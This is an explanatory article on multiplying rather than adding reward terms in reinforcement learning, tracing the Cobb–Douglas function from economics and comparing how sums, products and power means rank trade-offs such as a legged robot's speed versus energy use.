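# Cobb–Douglas (multiplicative) aggregation of reward terms in reinforcement learning

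## Reward terms, weighted sums and the origin of the Cobb–Douglas function

Cobb–Douglas aggregation combines several scores into one by raising each to a power and multiplying the results. Economists use the function to describe how labour and capital combine into output, or how goods combine into a consumer's satisfaction. It can also be used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying things out and receiving numerical rewards. Designers usually have several goals for the program and add up the scores for each with weights, but they can multiply the scores instead. The two methods can rank the same behaviours differently, so the choice between them can change what the program learns to do.

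### Agents, rewards and returns

A four-legged robot might have to cross a yard quickly without draining its battery. The program that controls the robot is called the agent. Many times a second, the agent reads the current state (joint angles, tilt and speed) and chooses an action, which here is a set of motor commands. The rule it uses to choose an action in each state is called its policy, and learning means changing that rule. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number calculated with a formula the designer wrote beforehand, called the reward function.

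A reward covers a single time step, and an agent that chased the largest next reward would often do badly over the whole crossing. So the agent maximises the return, the sum of rewards over time. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, give the standard form, which in plain notation is

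G = r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

where r(t) is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead still counts for more than a third of its face value. With γ at 0.5, a reward only ten steps ahead counts for about a thousandth.

The value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent keeps following its current policy. A robot galloping towards a ditch may be collecting high rewards, but its state has a low value because it will soon fall. Many learning algorithms estimate this function from experience and then shift the policy towards actions that lead to higher-value states.

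### Several terms, one number

The robot's reward needs at least two parts because the designer wants it to move fast and save energy. Reward functions also grow because the truest measure of a task is often sparse, for instance 1 for success and 0 for anything else. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that agents can find it hard to learn from such a signal. A robot rewarded only for reaching the far side of the yard may move about for a very long time without receiving any reward. Designers therefore add rewards for moving forward, staying upright and not jerking the joints. Each of these separate scores is a reward term.

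Suppose the designer scores each of the robot's two terms from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and suppose the robot could learn any of four gaits, with these invented averages:

| Gait | Speed | Energy saved | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Trot | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Creep | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Stagger | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

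The trot beats the stagger on both speed and energy, so nobody who cares about both would choose the stagger, whatever weights they used. The other three gaits are Pareto-optimal, a term named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, which means that no available gait improves on any of them in one objective without doing worse in the other.

The two columns of scores give no ranking of the sprint, the trot and the creep. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) explains that when the reward is a vector, with one number per objective, policies are only partially ordered, so some pairs have a clear winner and others have none. To rank them all, someone has to supply a function that maps the vector to a single number. This is called a utility function or scalarisation function, and it expresses what the user wants rather than what happened in the environment.

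The weighted sum is the simplest such function:

R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + … + wK·rK

for K reward terms r1 to rK and weights w1 to wK. Besides being easy to read, it has a mathematical convenience that helps to explain its popularity. Returns are sums over time, and sums can be taken in any order. If G1 is the return from speed alone and G2 the return from energy saved alone, with the same discounting, then adding the two terms at every step and totalling over the episode gives w1·G1 + w2·G2, exactly as if the designer had totalled each objective separately and weighted the totals at the end. A product has no such property, and with it the designer must also decide when to multiply.

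With equal weights, the trot is the best gait in the table. Raising the weight on speed from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the sprint best, although it saves a third as much energy as the trot. The switch happens at a weight of about 0.57, but a designer can't know this before training the robot, because the four gaits and their scores are found only through training. If speed were in metres per second and energy in joules, the weights would have to convert units as well as express priorities.

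### How designers settle the numbers

Practitioners mostly guess at a reward function, train an agent with it, look at the result and adjust the function. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners about the reward function each had designed most recently (half had been working on a robotics task), and 22 said they had refined it by trial and error. Asked how they had arrived at the first version, with several answers allowed, 15 named intuition about how the agent would learn and 15 had reused someone else's function. The most common way to judge a candidate function was to watch the trained agent, as 18 of them did. Seven had changed the function after catching the agent exploiting a loophole in it. An earlier review of work on autonomous driving, cited by Booth and colleagues, found that the reward function in every publication it covered had been designed by trial and error.

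The survey had a small sample of 24 people and covered reward functions as a whole. Weights are part of a reward function, so it is reasonable to suppose that people tune them the same way, but the survey did not measure that separately.

The same paper has firmer evidence on how well the method works. Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts 55 minutes to work on a toy problem. An agent in a small grid has to keep itself fed for as many of 200 time steps as possible. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and the agent cannot eat while thirsty. The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. In 53% of cases the resulting reward function did not encode the task, meaning that an agent maximising it perfectly would not have done what the expert wanted. For example, if being hungry but not thirsty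 earns at least as much as being fed, the best plan is to walk to the water and keep drinking.

Booth and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how their experts thought about reward. The experts tended to treat it as a grade for each situation, based on how much better or worse that situation was than others. But the learning algorithm adds up the grades over time, and grades that look sensible individually can produce a total that favors bad behavior.

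Numbers chosen by trial and error are also tied to the conditions in which they were tested. In one test, the researchers used the same four reward numbers to train a thousand agents with a discount factor of 0.99 and another thousand with 0.5. Over the whole of training, agents in the first group were fed for about 99,000 time steps on average, and those in the second for about 10,000. These reward numbers are not quite the same as weights on terms, but the result is a reason to doubt weights inherited from a project that used a different algorithm and discount factor.

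The survey shows that few designers could defend their current formula as the result of anything more principled than repeated adjustment. This is not an argument for multiplying reward terms, because a product has exponents that a designer must also choose and can get wrong.

### From American factories to a general formula

The product of powers is usually called the Cobb–Douglas function, after a study of American manufacturing. Paul Douglas, an economist, described its origin in *Comments on the Cobb-Douglas Production Function* (Douglas, 1967). In the spring of 1927 he was lecturing at Amherst College and had plotted the number of workers, the stock of fixed capital and physical output in American manufacturing from 1899 to 1922 on logarithmic paper. Capital had grown fastest and labour slowest. The output curve lay between them, about a quarter to a third of the way up from labour to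 capital. Douglas asked Charles Cobb, a mathematician at the college, for a function that would fit.

The logarithmic paper all but gives the answer away. If output P lies a quarter of the way from labour L to capital C on a logarithmic scale, then

log P = 0.75·log L + 0.25·log C

and undoing the logarithms gives P = L^0.75 × C^0.25. A weighted sum of logarithms is a product of powers. The formula that Cobb proposed, as Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of Douglas’s Production Function Research Program*, reports it, was P = b·L^k·C^(1−k), and fitting it by least squares gave k = 0.75, with the constant b at 1.01. The two men published it in 1928.

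The exponents show that one per cent more labour, with capital unchanged, goes with about three quarters of one per cent more output, and one per cent more capital, with labour unchanged, goes with a quarter of one per cent more. Because the exponents add to 1, a one per cent increase in both inputs goes with a one per cent increase in output. Cobb and Douglas had assumed that the exponents add to 1. David Durand, an economist at Cornell, objected that research ought to establish this, and from 1938 Douglas let the two exponents vary independently. Their sum stayed close to 1, with labour at about 0.65 and capital at about 0.35.

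Sources disagree about who had the function first. Douglas credited the English economist Philip Wicksteed, but at the start of *An Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws of Distribution* (1894), Wicksteed stated a more general condition: the product is some function of the factors of production, P = f(a, b, c, …), such that multiplying every factor by the same number multiplies the product by that number. The Cobb–Douglas form with exponents adding to 1 satisfies this condition, but so does a weighted sum. Lloyd (1998), in *The Origins of the Von Thunen-Mill-Pareto-Wicksell-Cobb-Douglas Function*, names four predecessors, and Wicksteed is not among them. Two of the four, the German Johann Heinrich von Thünen and the Swede Knut Wicksell, had written down the production function explicitly, and Humphrey (1997), in *Algebraic Production Functions and Their Uses Before Cobb-Douglas*, names the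 same two.

The Cobb–Douglas function is also used as a utility function, where the inputs are goods and the output is how well off they leave the consumer. This use is the closest to reward design. Pareto had worked out several consequences of one version of it as early as 1892, according to *Pareto and the Wicksell–Cobb–Douglas Functional Form* (1998), about nine years before Wicksell's production function and well before Cobb and Douglas met, although textbooks tend to present the utility function as a later borrowing from the theory of production. Wicksteed's essay connects the two uses by suggesting that a community's total satisfaction be regarded as a "product" and the commodities it consumes as the factors that produce it. Cobb–Douglas reward aggregation replaces those commodities with reward terms.

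Cobb and Douglas fitted their exponents to output data, but a reward designer normally has no such data from which to estimate them. The exponents in a reward represent the designer's preferences, just as those in a utility function represent a consumer's. The long argument among economists over whether the formula describes real economies therefore has no bearing on its use in a reward.

For K reward terms, none of them negative, the Cobb–Douglas product is

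R = r1^a1 × r2^a2 × … × rK^aK

where each exponent a1 to aK is a positive number that does the work a weight does in the sum. The economists' constant b can go, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. When the exponents add to 1, the result stays on the scale of the terms: a robot that scores 0.6 on everything scores 0.6 overall. With both exponents at 0.5, the trot keeps its 0.60 while the sprint and the creep fall to about 0.42. A robot that never moves, with a speed of 0 and a perfect 1 for energy saved, gets 0 from this product and 0.5 from the equally weighted sum, nearly as much as the sprint.

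Several fields arrived at this formula, or a special case of it, and each has its own name for it:

- Weighted geometric mean is the statistician's name, for the case in which the exponents add to 1.
- Weighted product model is the name in operations research, where analysts use it to rank options such as sites or suppliers on several criteria.
- Nash product comes from bargaining theory, after the mathematician John Nash: the terms are the gains of different parties over what each would have without an agreement. Economists who apply the idea to a whole society speak of Nash welfare.
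- Product t-norm belongs to fuzzy logic, in which statements have degrees of truth from 0 to 1 and the truth of "A and B" is the product of the two degrees. All the exponents are then 1.

Reinforcement learning papers mostly use the names "multiplicative reward", which is especially common in robotics, and "geometric mean". They use "Nash welfare" when the reward terms belong to different people or agents, "product t-norm" when the designer starts from a logical description of the task, and occasionally "weighted product". The economists' name, "Cobb–Douglas", is rare in work on reward design, so a reader who searches for "Cobb–Douglas reward" will miss most of the relevant literature.

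## How the product trades one objective against another

Adding two scores and multiplying them trade one objective against the other at different rates. For a single finished outcome, let x be the robot's speed and y the energy it saved, each between 0 and 1. Economists call the rate of trade-off the marginal rate of substitution. It is the amount of y the designer could give up per unit of x gained, for a very small gain, without changing the overall score. It equals the rate at which the score rises with x divided by the rate at which it rises with y.

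### A fixed price and a moving price

For the weighted sum w1·x + w2·y, the two rates are w1 and w2, so the marginal rate of substitution is w1/w2 at every outcome. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, define the trade-off between two features of a linear reward as this ratio. In their example, an assistant has to book one of four flights: nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 or one hour for $9. If the traveller values an hour at $2, the ticket price plus the value of the time comes to $19, $12, $10 and $11, so the two-hour flight is best. The $2 applies equally to the ninth hour of a long flight and the last hour of a short one.

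For the product x^a·y^b, the score rises with x at the rate a·x^(a−1)·y^b and with y at the rate b·x^a·y^(b−1). Dividing one by the other leaves

marginal rate of substitution = (a/b)·(y/x)

so the price depends on how much of each the robot already has. With equal exponents, an outcome of (0.5, 0.5) gives a price of 1, and a little more speed is worth an equal amount of energy saved. At (0.9, 0.1) the price is one ninth. Speed is plentiful there and energy saving is scarce, so 0.01 more speed justifies giving up only about 0.001 of energy saved. In percentages the price doesn't move at all: one per cent more x is always worth a/b per cent of y.

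The sum and the product therefore score lopsided outcomes differently. Under an equally weighted sum, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) both score 0.5. Under the geometric mean, which is the product with both exponents at 0.5, they score 0.3 and 0.5.

When an exponent is below 1, its term also has diminishing returns. With energy saved at 0.5 and both exponents at 0.5, raising speed from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 0.09 to the score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 0.04. The gain also depends on the other term. Raising speed from 0.5 to 0.6 adds three times as much when energy saved is at 0.9 as when it is at 0.1. In a weighted sum, the same increase in speed adds the same amount whatever the values of the two terms.

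If both exponents are 1, the score is x·y, which rises linearly with x when y is fixed, so there are no diminishing returns. It still ranks outcomes the same way as the geometric mean, because x·y is the square of that mean and squaring non-negative numbers preserves their order. Only the ratio of the exponents affects how the product ranks finished outcomes. Their size also matters when a designer adds or averages scores over time or over chance events.

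Taking the logarithm of the product gives a weighted sum of logarithms and doesn't change how outcomes are ranked. Maximising the product is therefore equivalent to maximising that sum, as *Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences* (2023) points out in a study of donors who divide money among charities. A designer who multiplies terms is in effect adding their proportional changes instead of their absolute ones.

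Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily a rule exchanges one term for another. It is the percentage change in the ratio y/x that accompanies a 1% change in the marginal rate of substitution along a curve of equal score. For the product, the marginal rate of substitution is proportional to y/x, so the elasticity is 1. For the sum, the rate stays at w1/w2 whatever the ratio, so the elasticity is infinite. For the minimum of the two terms, the elasticity is 0, because a surplus in the higher term never makes up for a shortfall in the lower one.

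Suppose a new motor makes the robot give up twice as much speed as before to save each unit of energy. The best ratio of energy saved to speed halves under the product and stays the same under the minimum. Under the sum, the best outcome may jump from saving as much energy as possible to going as fast as possible.

### Zeros and near-zeros

A single zero makes the product zero, however high the other terms are, as it did for the robot that never moves. *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization* (Lampariello, Sagratella and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of function a barrier, meaning that it has one constant value wherever any term is zero and a higher value wherever all terms are positive. If the robot can achieve at least one outcome with every term above zero, the outcome with the highest product also has every term above zero.

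A zero in any term makes the whole product zero, so the product cannot rank failures against each other. A robot that stands still with a full battery scores 0, and so does one that stands still and drains its battery, although the first is plainly better. Giving each term a small positive minimum restores the ranking, but a failure then no longer reduces the score to zero.

When every term is above zero, a high score on one can compensate for a low score on another. Under the geometric mean, speed and energy-saving scores of (1.0, 0.25) tie with (0.5, 0.5), so doubling the speed score makes up for halving the energy-saving score. The maximum possible score limits this compensation. With two equally weighted terms that can't exceed 1, an overall score of 0.5 guarantees that neither is below 0.25. With five such terms, four perfect scores and one of about 0.03 also have a geometric mean of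 0.5. The equally weighted sum gives that outcome 0.81, so the product still penalises the bad term far more heavily. But a designer who wants every term to be at least 0.25 can't rely on a good overall score and needs a hard limit.

### Where each rule lands on a frontier

The outcomes so far have been hand-picked. In practice, the robot's body and surroundings limit which pairs of scores it can reach, and the Pareto-optimal pairs form a frontier. Suppose this frontier is the straight line x + y = 1, so that raising the speed score lowers the energy-saving score by the same amount. Suppose also that speed matters more, with a weight or exponent of 0.7, compared with 0.3 for energy saving.

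On the line y = 1 − x, the weighted sum 0.7x + 0.3y equals 0.3 + 0.4x. This increases up to x = 1, so the sum is highest at (1, 0), where the robot saves no energy. The product is highest where its marginal rate of substitution, (0.7/0.3)·(y/x), equals the rate at which the robot can exchange the two terms along the line. That rate is 1, so the best point is (0.7, 0.3).

The weights in the sum are a poor guide to the resulting mixture. Any weight on speed above 0.5 leads to (1, 0), any weight below 0.5 leads to (0, 1), and at exactly 0.5 every point on the line ties. The exponents in the product give the share of the robot's "budget" that goes to each objective, and these shares stay the same when the trade-off changes. Suppose each unit of energy saving now requires giving up two units of speed instead of one, so the frontier is x + 2y = 1. The best outcome under the product is (0.7, 0.15),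 and speed still takes 70% of the budget. Only the Cobb–Douglas function keeps the shares constant. *A note on the Cobb-Douglas function* (2024) shows this for production. If a firm has constant returns to scale, and labour's share of its costs stays constant when it minimises cost at any level of output, its production function must be Cobb–Douglas.

The sum and the product have optima closer together when the frontier bulges outwards. On the quarter circle x² + y² = 1, where x is speed and y is energy saved, each equal increase in speed reduces the energy saved by more than the last. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the sum is highest at about (0.92, 0.39). The product, with the same values as exponents, is highest at about (0.84, 0.55). A designer could reach that second point with a sum by changing the weights to about 0.60 and 0.40.

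More generally, Lampariello and colleagues prove that maximising a Cobb–Douglas function with suitable parameters can recover any Pareto-optimal point. Their proof assumes a convex problem, so the frontier has no dents. Any point on such a frontier also maximises a weighted sum for some choice of weights, although on a flat stretch like x + y = 1 it only ties with its neighbours. On a frontier that bulges outward, a designer can therefore reach a balanced compromise with either rule, and the practical question is how easily they can find the right parameters.

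The product and the weighted sum differ more sharply when the Pareto frontier bends inward. Suppose the robot can only sprint, creep or amble, and these gaits score (0.9, 0.2), (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5), with speed listed first. The amble is Pareto-optimal because each of the other gaits does worse on one of the two terms. With equal weights, however, the weighted sum is 0.55 for the sprint and the creep and 0.5 for the amble. Shifting weight from one term to the other raises the score of either the sprint or the creep and leaves the amble at 0.5, so no weighted sum makes the amble best. The geometric mean is 0.5 for the amble and about 0.42 for the other two. If the two exponents add to 1, the amble stays best for any exponent on speed between about 0.39 and 0.61.

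If the amble scored only (0.4, 0.4), it would still be Pareto-optimal, but no choice of exponents would make it best. The product can select points in shallow dents in the frontier, but not in deep ones. Its logarithm is a weighted sum of the terms' logarithms, so it can select only points that don't lie in a dent when the frontier is plotted on logarithmic axes. Taking the minimum of the two terms would select even this worse amble, since its lower score is 0.4 and the lower score of each extreme is 0.2.

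The trade-off curve √x + √y = 1 between objectives x and y bends towards the origin, but it bows outwards when plotted on logarithmic axes. With exponents 0.7 and 0.3, the product is highest at (0.49, 0.09), and a designer can reach every point on the curve except the two ends by changing the exponents. With the same numbers as weights, the sum is highest at (1, 0), and no weights reach any point between the ends. The ends are also Pareto-optimal, but the product can't reach them with positive exponents because one objective is zero at each end, which makes the product zero. This favours the sum if the designer would be happy with a robot that does only one of the two things.

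Dents in the Pareto front matter less if the designer cares only about averages. A robot that sprints on half its crossings and creeps on the rest averages (0.55, 0.55), which is better than the amble on both objectives, although none of its individual crossings is balanced.

### The family that contains both rules

The sum and the product are two members of one family, so a designer can also choose something between or beyond them. Statisticians call it the power mean. Economists call it the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, because the elasticity is the same at every outcome. For weights that add to 1, it is

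M = (w1·x^p + w2·y^p)^(1/p)

where p is a number the designer picks. With p = 1 this is the weighted sum. The formula breaks down at p = 0, but its limit there is the product. For p close to 0, x^p is approximately 1 + p·log x, so M is approximately (1 + p·(w1·log x + w2·log y))^(1/p), and as p shrinks this approaches x^w1·y^w2. The weights have become exponents.

The marginal rate of substitution for the whole family is (w1/w2)·(y/x)^(1−p), and the elasticity is 1/(1 − p) for p below 1. With equal weights, the outcome (0.9, 0.1) scores as follows, while (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5 in every row:

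| p | Name | Score of (0.9, 0.1) | Elasticity of substitution | Does one zero make the score zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.10 | 0 | Yes |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.18 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.30 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.5 | (no common name) | 0.40 | 2 | No |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.50 | Infinite | No |
| 2 | Root mean square | 0.64 | (does not apply) | No |
| ∞ | Maximum | 0.90 | (does not apply) | No |

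When p is above 1, a lopsided outcome scores higher than a balanced one with the same total, which is rarely what a designer wants when every term matters. Between 0 and 1, the balanced outcome scores higher, but a zero in one term does not make the whole score zero. This range deserves more attention from designers who like the product's diminishing returns but worry about its zeros.

*Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, 2025) builds a small language for robot objectives on power means. Each objective gets a score from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete fulfilment), and "A and B" means the power mean of the two scores with p at 0 or below, where a lower p makes the "and" stricter.

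They prefer means to the plain product from fuzzy logic, x·y, because the plain product falls when a designer lists the same objective twice. If an objective scores 0.6, listing it twice gives a geometric mean of 0.6 but a plain product of 0.36, even though the robot's performance is the same. The two rank outcomes identically for a fixed list of terms, so the difference matters only when someone reads the score as a degree of success or compares scores across lists of different lengths.

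When means are nested, the grouping of the terms can change the result, as El Mabsout and colleagues acknowledge. For example, taking the geometric mean of x and y, then the geometric mean of that result and z, gives z an exponent of 0.5 and x and y exponents of 0.25 each. A designer who nests objectives this way prioritizes z over x and y, perhaps without noticing. Writing all the terms as one product with explicit exponents avoids this problem.

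Theory also gives a reason to look within this family. In *Preference symmetries, partial differential equations, and functional forms for utility*, Tyson proves that a consumer's preferences over bundles of two goods fit a CES function if and only if they meet two conditions. They can be represented by a function that adds a separate contribution from each good, and by a possibly different function that doubles when both goods double. A designer who accepts both conditions for reward terms has only p and the weights left to choose.

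### Units and zero points

Suppose the designer calculated the speed scores of the four gaits in the robot's first table by dividing each gait's speed by a guess at the robot's top speed. If a colleague divides by a number twice as large, every speed score halves, even though the robot has not changed.

| Gait | Halved speed score | Energy saved | Equally weighted sum | Geometric mean, before | Geometric mean, after |
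|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Trot | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Creep | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Stagger | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

Multiplying x by t changes the best gait under the sum from the trot to the creep, because it has the same effect as multiplying x's weight by t. Under the product, every gait's score shrinks by the same factor, t^a, so their order stays the same: (t·x)^a·y^b = t^a·(x^a·y^b).

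Shifting the zero point of the reward terms can change how the product ranks outcomes. For example, the outcomes (1.0, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5) tie under the geometric mean, but adding 0.1 to all four numbers puts the lopsided outcome ahead, at about 0.62 against 0.60. In a weighted sum, adding a constant to a term raises every outcome by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

Tyson shows that preferences are Cobb–Douglas exactly when rescaling any one term never changes the ranking, and are those of a weighted sum exactly when adding a constant to any one term never changes it. His proof assumes that preferences are smooth and that more of each term is better. A designer who trusts the zero of each scale but not its unit therefore has a reason to multiply the terms, while one who trusts the units but not the zeros has a reason to add them.

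### The axioms behind the product

Tyson's result belongs to a longer tradition of deriving the product from conditions a reasonable rule should meet. The best-known case is Nash's bargaining solution of 1950. Two people can reach any of a range of agreements, and each agreement gives each of them some level of utility. If they fail to agree, they get a fixed fallback. Nash asked for a rule that would pick one agreement in every such problem and laid down four conditions:

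- Efficiency: no other available agreement makes one person better off without making the other worse off.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both people gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero point of one person's utility doesn't change which agreement the rule picks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing agreements that the rule didn't pick doesn't change its choice.

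The only rule that meets all four conditions is to maximise the product of the two people's gains over the fallback. Nash could allow the zero point to move because he measured gains from the fallback, which moves with it. Symmetry makes the exponents equal.

*Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) shows geometrically why rescaling two people's gains doesn't change which agreement has the largest product. The possible agreements form a region in the plane, with one person's gain along each axis. The product of the gains is the area of a rectangle with one corner at the origin and the opposite corner at the agreement. Stretching the axes by factors of k and m multiplies the area of every such rectangle by km, so the largest rectangle remains the largest. Stretching the axes by different factors can, however, change which agreement maximizes the sum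 of the gains or the smaller of the two gains.

Consumer theory has a more direct result, because it starts from a ranking instead of a bargain. Voorneveld (2008), in *From preferences to Cobb-Douglas utility*, characterises the preferences that a Cobb–Douglas function can represent. Caradonna and Chambers (2024), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, state one such characterisation, which they credit to Walter Trockel: Cobb–Douglas preferences are the only ones that are continuous (tiny changes don't cause jumps in the ranking), monotone (more is better) and unaffected by rescaling each coordinate by its own positive factor.

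The core of the argument, for positive amounts, uses logarithmic paper, where rescaling the coordinates slides every point by the same distance in the same direction. Suppose outcomes A and B tie, and let M be the point halfway between them on the paper. If M were better than A, then sliding both points by half the distance from A to B would carry A to M and M to B. Since rescaling preserves the ranking, B would be better than M and therefore better than A, which contradicts the tie. The same reasoning rules out M being worse, so M ties with both. Repeating the step fills in a straight line of ties, and sliding that line gives parallel lines for all other scores. These are the level curves of a weighted sum of logarithms, which is the Cobb–Douglas function in logarithmic form.

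Argenziano and Gilboa (2017), in *Psychophysical Foundations of the Cobb-Douglas Utility Function*, derive the same function from the limits of human perception. They start from Weber's law, a finding in psychology that people notice a change in a stimulus only when it exceeds a fixed percentage of the starting level. They also assume separability, which means that how well a consumer can tell two amounts of one good apart doesn't depend on how much the consumer has of the others. Together these imply a weighted sum of logarithms in which each good's weight is 1/δ, where δ is the smallest noticeable change in the logarithm of that good.

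This would give a way to set the robot's exponents. If the smallest changes its owner notices are 5% in speed and 20% in energy saved, the exponents are about 0.79 and 0.21. It seems doubtful that a designer should accept them, since people may care a great deal about things they perceive poorly. Argenziano and Gilboa offer the result as a description of consumers and call the resulting preferences too simple for many purposes.

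### Do reward terms meet the axioms?

These results depend mostly on scale invariance, so the case for multiplying depends largely on whether scale invariance suits reward terms. It suits Nash's problem because the two utilities belong to different people, and on the usual view in economics nobody can say whether one person's unit of satisfaction is larger than another's. The same argument applies when reward terms stand for the interests of different people.

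A single designer sets the objectives for a robot's speed and energy use, can compare them, and probably has views on how much of one to trade for the other. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives (2025)*, a paper on Nash's axioms, similarly argues that the scale-invariance axiom is questionable when the welfare function comes from outside the bargain. It also shows that other axioms, including the full independence condition and homogeneity, still lead to weighted products, so giving up scale invariance isn't enough to justify using a sum instead.

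Measurement theory suggests a more practical test, based on whether a term's unit and zero are arbitrary. Sokolov (2011) derives the Cobb–Douglas production function from measurement theory, working with statements whose truth or falsity is unchanged by any permissible change of scale. Speed in metres per second has a natural zero but an arbitrary unit, so a ranking that depends on the unit is suspect. Temperature in degrees Celsius has an arbitrary unit and an arbitrary zero, so multiplying it by anything makes little sense. If a term runs from 0 for complete failure to 1 for complete success, and both ends have a definite meaning, neither its unit nor its zero is arbitrary, so the designer doesn't need scale invariance.

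The product also commits the designer to strange trades. Suppose x is speed and y is a safety score. With equal exponents, (1.0, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.02) tie, because doubling one term exactly offsets halving the other. Few people would halve a robot's speed for a tiny safety gain that leaves it almost completely unsafe. I think this is the strongest objection to treating the axioms as a justification. A designer can check for the problem by writing down a few such pairs and asking whether they are equally good.

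Argenziano and Gilboa point out that separability also fails when goods complement or replace one another, as reward terms often do. A smooth gait may matter only when the robot is carrying something fragile, and a term for staying upright overlaps with a term for not stumbling. Neither a product nor a sum of the separate terms captures these relationships, so the designer has to merge or redefine the terms before combining them.

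A plain sum is right when the terms are already in the same unit of value. For example, a delivery robot might have a budget of €5 a day for electricity and a choice of two plans. Plan A earns €10 and spends €4, while plan B earns €7 and spends €2. Adding the earnings to the unspent budget gives €11 for A and €10 for B, so A leaves the owner €1 richer. Multiplying them gives 10 × 1 = 10 for A and 7 × 3 = 21 for B, so the worse plan scores more than twice as high. A euro saved is worth the same as a euro earned, however much the owner has saved or earned, so the rate at which one term trades for the other should stay fixed. The product would also wrongly give a score of zero to a very good day on which the robot earns €50 but spends its whole electricity budget.

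## Preparing the terms: scaling, zero points, floors and exponents

Replacing the plus signs in a weighted-sum reward with multiplication signs seldom works. The sum usually mixes bonuses and penalties in different units, and a score of zero may have no particular meaning. This works in a sum because the weights convert the terms to a common scale. A product needs terms that are never negative, a zero that represents actual failure, and exponents instead of weights.

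### Negative terms

Negative terms can make a product reward the wrong behaviour. If a robot gets −2 for wasting energy and −3 for jerky movement, the product is +6. If it doubles both faults, the terms become −4 and −6 and the product rises to +24, so an agent that maximises the product will learn to waste energy and move jerkily. If only one term is negative, improving a positive term lowers the product. With a speed score of 2 and a penalty of −3, the product is −6, and raising the speed score to 4 lowers it to −12. Fractional exponents such as 1/2 fail altogether, because a negative number has no real square root.

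When one reward term can go negative, multiplying by it can reverse the incentive that another term is meant to provide. *Adapt On-the-Go* (2023) multiplies a speed term by an uprightness term for a four-legged walking robot. The speed term is 1 − |(v − v*)/v*|^1.6, where v is the robot's forward speed and v* is the target. The uprightness term takes the cosine of the angle between the body's vertical axis and true vertical, rescales it to 0–1, and squares it. The product scales the speed reward by how upright the robot is, which is sensible as long as it walks roughly as intended. But if the robot slides backwards at half the target speed, the relative error is 1.5 and the speed term is about −0.91. An upright robot then earns −0.91, a robot on its side earns −0.23, and a robot on its back earns 0. Clipping the speed term at zero would remove this incentive to roll over.

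The sign of the reward also affects whether the agent has an incentive to shorten or prolong an episode. If no step can earn less than zero, ending the episode early never raises the return, so the agent has no incentive to crash to escape further penalties. It may, however, have an incentive to delay finishing. A robot that earns up to 1 per step until it reaches the far side of the yard can earn more by arriving later, unless the designer adds a bonus for finishing or lets the reward continue after arrival.

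*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) scaled the reward terms for a wheeled robot from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, to discourage the robot from learning to crash immediately. This scaling seems to do the opposite, because a robot that expects negative rewards can improve its return by crashing. Terms on this scale also can't be used in a product.

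### From penalties to scores

Many reward terms start out as penalties, such as an error or an amount of energy used, where 0 is perfect and larger numbers are worse. The simplest conversion subtracts the penalty from 1 and clips the result:

score = min(1, max(0, 1 − p))

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, used it to train a flight controller for a small four-rotor racing drone. Their tracking penalty is the gap between the rotation speed the pilot requests and the drone's actual rotation speed, divided by 300 degrees per second. An error of 30 degrees per second scores 0.9, and any error of 300 or more scores 0. Other penalties cover sudden changes in each motor's signal and how far each motor is from 34% thrust, the average needed to hover.

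*Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar linear scale for requirements such as "keep the speed above a minimum". The score is 1 whenever a car meets the requirement and falls linearly to 0 at the worst possible violation.

Work on simulated characters that imitate recorded movement tends to use an exponential, exp(−c·p) with c > 0, which also gives 1 for a perfect result but never reaches 0. *SFV* (2018), which trains characters to copy movements from video, scores pose as exp(−2·E), where E is the sum of the squared rotation errors of all the joints. With angles in radians, an error of about 34 degrees in one joint halves the score even if all the others are perfect. *Beyond Kinematics* (2026) describes a system for muscle-driven walking that scores joint positions and velocities in the same way. Both systems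 then take a weighted sum of the scores. In *SFV* the pose score has a weight of 0.65, so a character that fails completely on pose can still receive a reward of 0.35.

*Unified Simulation, Perception, and Generation of Human Behavior* (2022) instead defines its imitation reward as the product of four scores, including ones for pose, joint velocity and joint position. When a designer multiplies exponentials, the penalties end up in a sum:

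exp(−c1·p1) × exp(−c2·p2) = exp(−(c1·p1 + c2·p2))

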